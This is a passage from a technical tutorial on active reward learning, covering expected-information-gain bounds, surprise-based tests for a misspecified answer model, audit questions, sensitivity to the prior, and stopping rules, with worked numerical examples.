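$$\text{EIG}_{\min} = \frac{\delta\,\big(1 - e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\big)^2}{4\,|A|^2\,(|A|-1)^3\,|S|}$$

With 100 states, four actions, $\beta = 4$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, the shortfall in step 1 is 0.01 points. An expert is only $e^{0.04}$, or 1.04, times as likely to choose an action that is 0.01 points better than another. The minimum EIG is $1.3 \times 10^{-9}$ bits. The starting uncertainty covers 1,200 comparisons between actions, each with three possible outcomes, so it can be as high as 1,902 bits. Dividing 1,902 bits by the minimum EIG gives about $1.5 \times 10^{12}$ demonstrations.

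In the 10 × 10 grid with two starting squares, the weighted version of PAC-EIG met the same condition within about 50 queries. That grid had five actions, which raises the bound to about $9 \times 10^{12}$. Halving $\varepsilon$ roughly quadruples the bound, and halving $\delta$ doubles it. Bajgar and colleagues do not claim that the bound is tight, and an engineer can't use it to decide how many queries to plan for. It is mainly useful qualitatively, because it rules out getting stuck on an uninformative query, as the predictive-entropy learner did in the jail.

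The guarantee also uses the learner's posterior, so the 90% confidence describes an average over users drawn from its prior. For a particular user whose reward has prior probability $p$, the chance that the learner stops with a bad policy can be as high as $\delta/p$. To limit this chance to 5% for a user whose reward has a prior probability of 2%, the engineer has to set $\delta$ to 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.001. This calculation also assumes that the answer model is correct.

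### Why a falling score is weak evidence

EIG falls over time for almost any way of choosing questions. Kujala proves that with a finite candidate set, the EIG values of all the questions a learner asks add up to at most the starting entropy, on average under the learner's own model. With three equally likely candidates, this limit is 1.58 bits, so 50 questions average at most about 0.03 bits each, even if the learner chooses them badly.

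In *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, a discussion on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, michaelcohen (2023) questions the idea that an agent unsure of its reward function will act cautiously until it knows more. If the agent does not expect any observation to change its belief, it acts as if the average of its candidate rewards were the true one, however uncertain it is. Any caution therefore depends on the expected information gain, which tends toward zero. In a later comment, michaelcohen concludes that the agent would need a good grasp of the true reward by the time it stops gaining much information.

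Rohin Shah replies that a household robot doesn't have to find the perfect cleaning schedule, as long as it cleans fairly regularly. He sees two harder problems: constructing a set of candidates that is certain to include the truth, and interpreting observations correctly as evidence about the reward. These match the first two conditions for convergence.

The third condition can fail even if the learner has the right candidates and a perfect answer model. Suppose every red-eye in Alice's pool has one stop, and every daytime flight is nonstop. The learner can then infer from her answers that her penalties for a stop and an overnight leg add up to $8, but not how the $8 divides between them. If it considers overnight penalties of $0, $1 and so on up to $8, it is left with nine equally likely candidates and 3.17 bits of entropy, and every available query has an EIG of zero.

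In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) use the term "feasible set" for the rewards that remain possible given the feedback. They point out that most methods pick an arbitrary reward from this set and act on it, without estimating how large the resulting loss could be. They instead find the largest possible loss for each decision over the feasible set and choose the decision for which it is smallest. They call the worst-case loss of the chosen decision the "uninformativeness" of the feedback for that task.

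Suppose Alice's program must choose between the $6 red-eye and the $8 daytime flight, both nonstop. Buying the red-eye could leave her with up to $6 of regret, if the whole $8 penalty is for the overnight leg. Buying the daytime flight could leave her with at most $2, so the program should buy that one, and the uninformativeness is $2. If the program will only choose among flights like those in the pool, the uninformativeness is zero, because the program needs to know only the combined penalty.

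An engineer can check whether the query pool can separate the remaining candidates by comparing the highest EIG in the pool with the entropy of the belief. If the entropy is high and every EIG is near zero, the pool cannot separate them, and the engineer has to add different queries or accept the worst-case loss.

### Comparing surprise with its prediction

A wrong model often makes bad predictions, and the learner already computes a prediction for every query. The surprise of an answer is $-\log_2$ of the probability the learner gave it. If the model is right, the average surprise equals the predictive entropy, which is the first term of the EIG formula.

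After one "left" answer to query 1, the 49-49-2 belief becomes roughly 88-10-2. The learner then predicts another "left" with 81% probability, so its expected surprise is 0.69 bits. The actual average is 1.36 bits for a user with reward C, who answers at random, and 0.51 bits for a user with reward A.

One answer does not settle the matter, since a "right" has 2.4 bits of surprise but arrives 19% of the time even if the model is correct. The engineer should add up the surprise over the whole session, updating the belief after each answer as usual. A fair coin provides a simple standard of comparison. Someone who predicted every answer with a coin would have exactly one bit of surprise per answer. If the learner's model is right, the probability that its total surprise over $n$ answers ever exceeds

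$$n + \log_2(1/\alpha) \text{ bits}$$

is at most $\alpha$. This follows from Ville's inequality, a standard result in probability, and it holds however the learner chooses its questions. For a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, the alarm goes off when the total is more than 4.3 bits above the number of answers.

Suppose the engineer has left C out and the learner keeps asking query 1. If the user's answers alternate, the total surprise over ten answers is 17.4 bits, while the learner predicted 8.4. If the answers are random, the alarm goes off by the seventh answer in 55% of sessions and by the eleventh in 81%.

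However, the learner may stop too soon for the test to work. If it stops once it is 99% sure of A or B, it will stop before the alarm in 58% of these sessions. In a quarter of them, the first three answers agree and nothing looks wrong. The engineer can avoid some of these failures by having the learner ask several more questions after it first appears certain.

The alarm alone does not show the cause. If C is left out and the assumed $\beta$ is four times the true one, a user with reward A sets off the alarm with one mistake in the first nine answers. Average surprise well below the prediction suggests the opposite error, that the person is more consistent than the learner assumes.

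The test also has little power when the learner predicts close to 50% for each answer, because the surprise is then about one bit whichever answer the person gives. In the flight example, a good active learner ends up asking mostly such questions, since the most informative price gap is the one at which Alice is indifferent. The questions the learner chooses late in a session may therefore be poor tests of its model.

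### Adding audit questions

An audit question is one the engineer includes to test the learner's predictions, whatever its EIG. With C left out, query 2 has an EIG of zero, but it is an excellent audit question because the learner predicts an average surprise of 0.47 bits, while the actual average for a user with reward C is 3.0 bits.

The audit needs very few answers if the engineer chooses the right query. Two "left" answers in a row to query 2 have a probability of 1% under the learner's model and 81% for a user with reward C. If the engineer asks query 2 three times and treats two or more "left" answers as an alarm, the test detects 97% of users with reward C and has a false-alarm rate of 2.8%.

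In practice, the engineer doesn't know which questions will expose the problem and has to pick audit questions at random. The number of questions needed then depends mostly on how common the revealing questions are. The table assumes that one question in four is an audit.

| Share of the pool that would expose the problem | Average number of questions before two revealing audits |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 |
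| 20% | 40 |
| 5% | 160 |

If only one query in twenty involves the stove, random audits will probably miss the problem in a short session. The engineer can make catching it more likely by grouping the pool by situation and drawing audits from every group, including rare situations where a mistake would be serious. A company with many users can also combine their audits. If 100 users each answer two audit questions, the company has 200 answers to test the candidate set and the answer model, but it may still not know which users the model fits badly.

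A clean audit is limited evidence. If 20 random audits find no problem, queries that can reveal one could still make up as much as 14% of the pool at 95% confidence, even if auditing such a query always exposes the problem.

Paninski's random questions can become rarer over time because his theorem assumes a correct model, and the questions only have to keep the learner from neglecting part of the problem. Audit questions are meant to catch an incorrect model, so it is safer to keep asking them at a steady rate. In the three-reward example, they slow learning only slightly when C is in the set, because the learner can update on the answers like any others.

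### Repeating the calculation with other priors

The engineer can test the influence of the prior without asking the person more questions, by replacing the learner's starting belief and recomputing the posterior and the scores from the same answers. Experimenters in psychology choose the next stimulus with a similar procedure, adaptive design optimisation, and *Knowing what to know* examines how the choice of prior affects it.

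Suppose the learner has asked query 1 twice and heard "left" both times. These are the results for two priors:

| Prior | Probability of A | Probability of C | EIG of query 1 | EIG of query 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49-49-2 | 97.6% | 1.2% | 0.04 bits | 0.03 bits |
| Flat | 75.7% | 23.4% | 0.13 bits | 0.40 bits |

The learner seems to have little left to learn with the 49-49-2 prior, but with the flat prior and the same answers, it still has a lot to learn, and query 2 is clearly the better question. The learner's confidence that the stove does not matter therefore comes mostly from its prior.

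The odds of C against A are 24.5 times as high with the flat prior as with the other prior, and this ratio stays fixed because each answer multiplies both odds by the same factor. The difference stops mattering only once the evidence is strong enough to outweigh it, which takes two or three "left" answers to query 2. For a continuous reward, the engineer could try doubling the prior's spread or removing the demonstrations from it.

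If the same question scores best under every prior, the learner can ask it. Otherwise, a question that scores fairly well under all of them is a reasonable choice. But agreement is reassuring only if the priors differ in the right way. Comparing priors cannot reveal a reward that they all exclude, so it does not replace audits.

### When to stop asking

In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues give the learner a stopping rule. Each query $Q$ has a cost $c(Q)$, which can reflect the person's time or how hard the question is to interpret. The learner picks the query with the highest value of

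$$\text{EIG}(Q) - c(Q)$$

and stops when even the best value is negative. They present a theorem that this is the optimal time to stop. The argument is that a group of questions never has more expected information than the sum of their separate EIG values, because the answers may overlap. If no single question is worth its cost, no group of questions can be either.

That argument holds for questions fixed in advance, but a learner can decide after each answer whether to continue. Suppose it gives A a probability of 90% and B 10%, and each question costs 0.22 bits. Query 1 has an EIG of 0.21 bits, so the learner stops under the rule. It would do better to ask once and continue only if the answer is "right", which would make A and B equally likely and give a second question an EIG of 0.53 bits. This plan has an expected gain of 0.31 bits and an expected cost of 0.26 bits. The rule can therefore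 lead to stopping too early even when the learner's model is correct, because it doesn't include the value of further questions after a surprising answer.

The rule also requires the engineer to set the minimum expected information gain, in bits, that justifies asking a question. Bıyık and colleagues tuned this minimum on 100 simulated users whose true reward weights they knew. For each user, they found the value that would have made the learner stop once its agreement with the true weights had levelled off, then used the average value on 100 new simulated users. The learner stopped at close to the best time in all four environments. But the new users resembled the ones used for tuning, and the study with real people did not test the rule because it used a fixed number of questions.

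Kujala instead chooses the query with the highest EIG per unit of expected cost. He proves that, for continuous rewards, this makes the belief as narrow as possible near the truth in the long run for a given total cost. The rule suits an engineer who has a fixed amount of a person's time and does not want to convert minutes into bits, but the budget then determines when to stop.

Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their approach depends on the accuracy of the answer model, but the stopping rule depends just as much on the prior. Suppose the learner starts from the 49-49-2 belief and stops when no question is expected to yield more than 0.1 bits. A user with reward C has a 50% chance of giving the same answer to the first two questions, after which the learner stops, 98% sure of A or B. There is a further 25% chance that it stops after four answers. Three out of four users with reward C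 are therefore never asked about the stove.

The engineer can reduce this risk by requiring the rule to hold under the flat prior as well. After two "left" answers, query 2 has an EIG of 0.40 bits under the flat prior, well above the cost, so the learner asks it. A user with reward C answers "left" 90% of the time, and after that answer the learner continues. A user with reward A answers "right" 90% of the time. That answer lowers every EIG below 0.1 bits under both priors, so the learner stops after one extra question.
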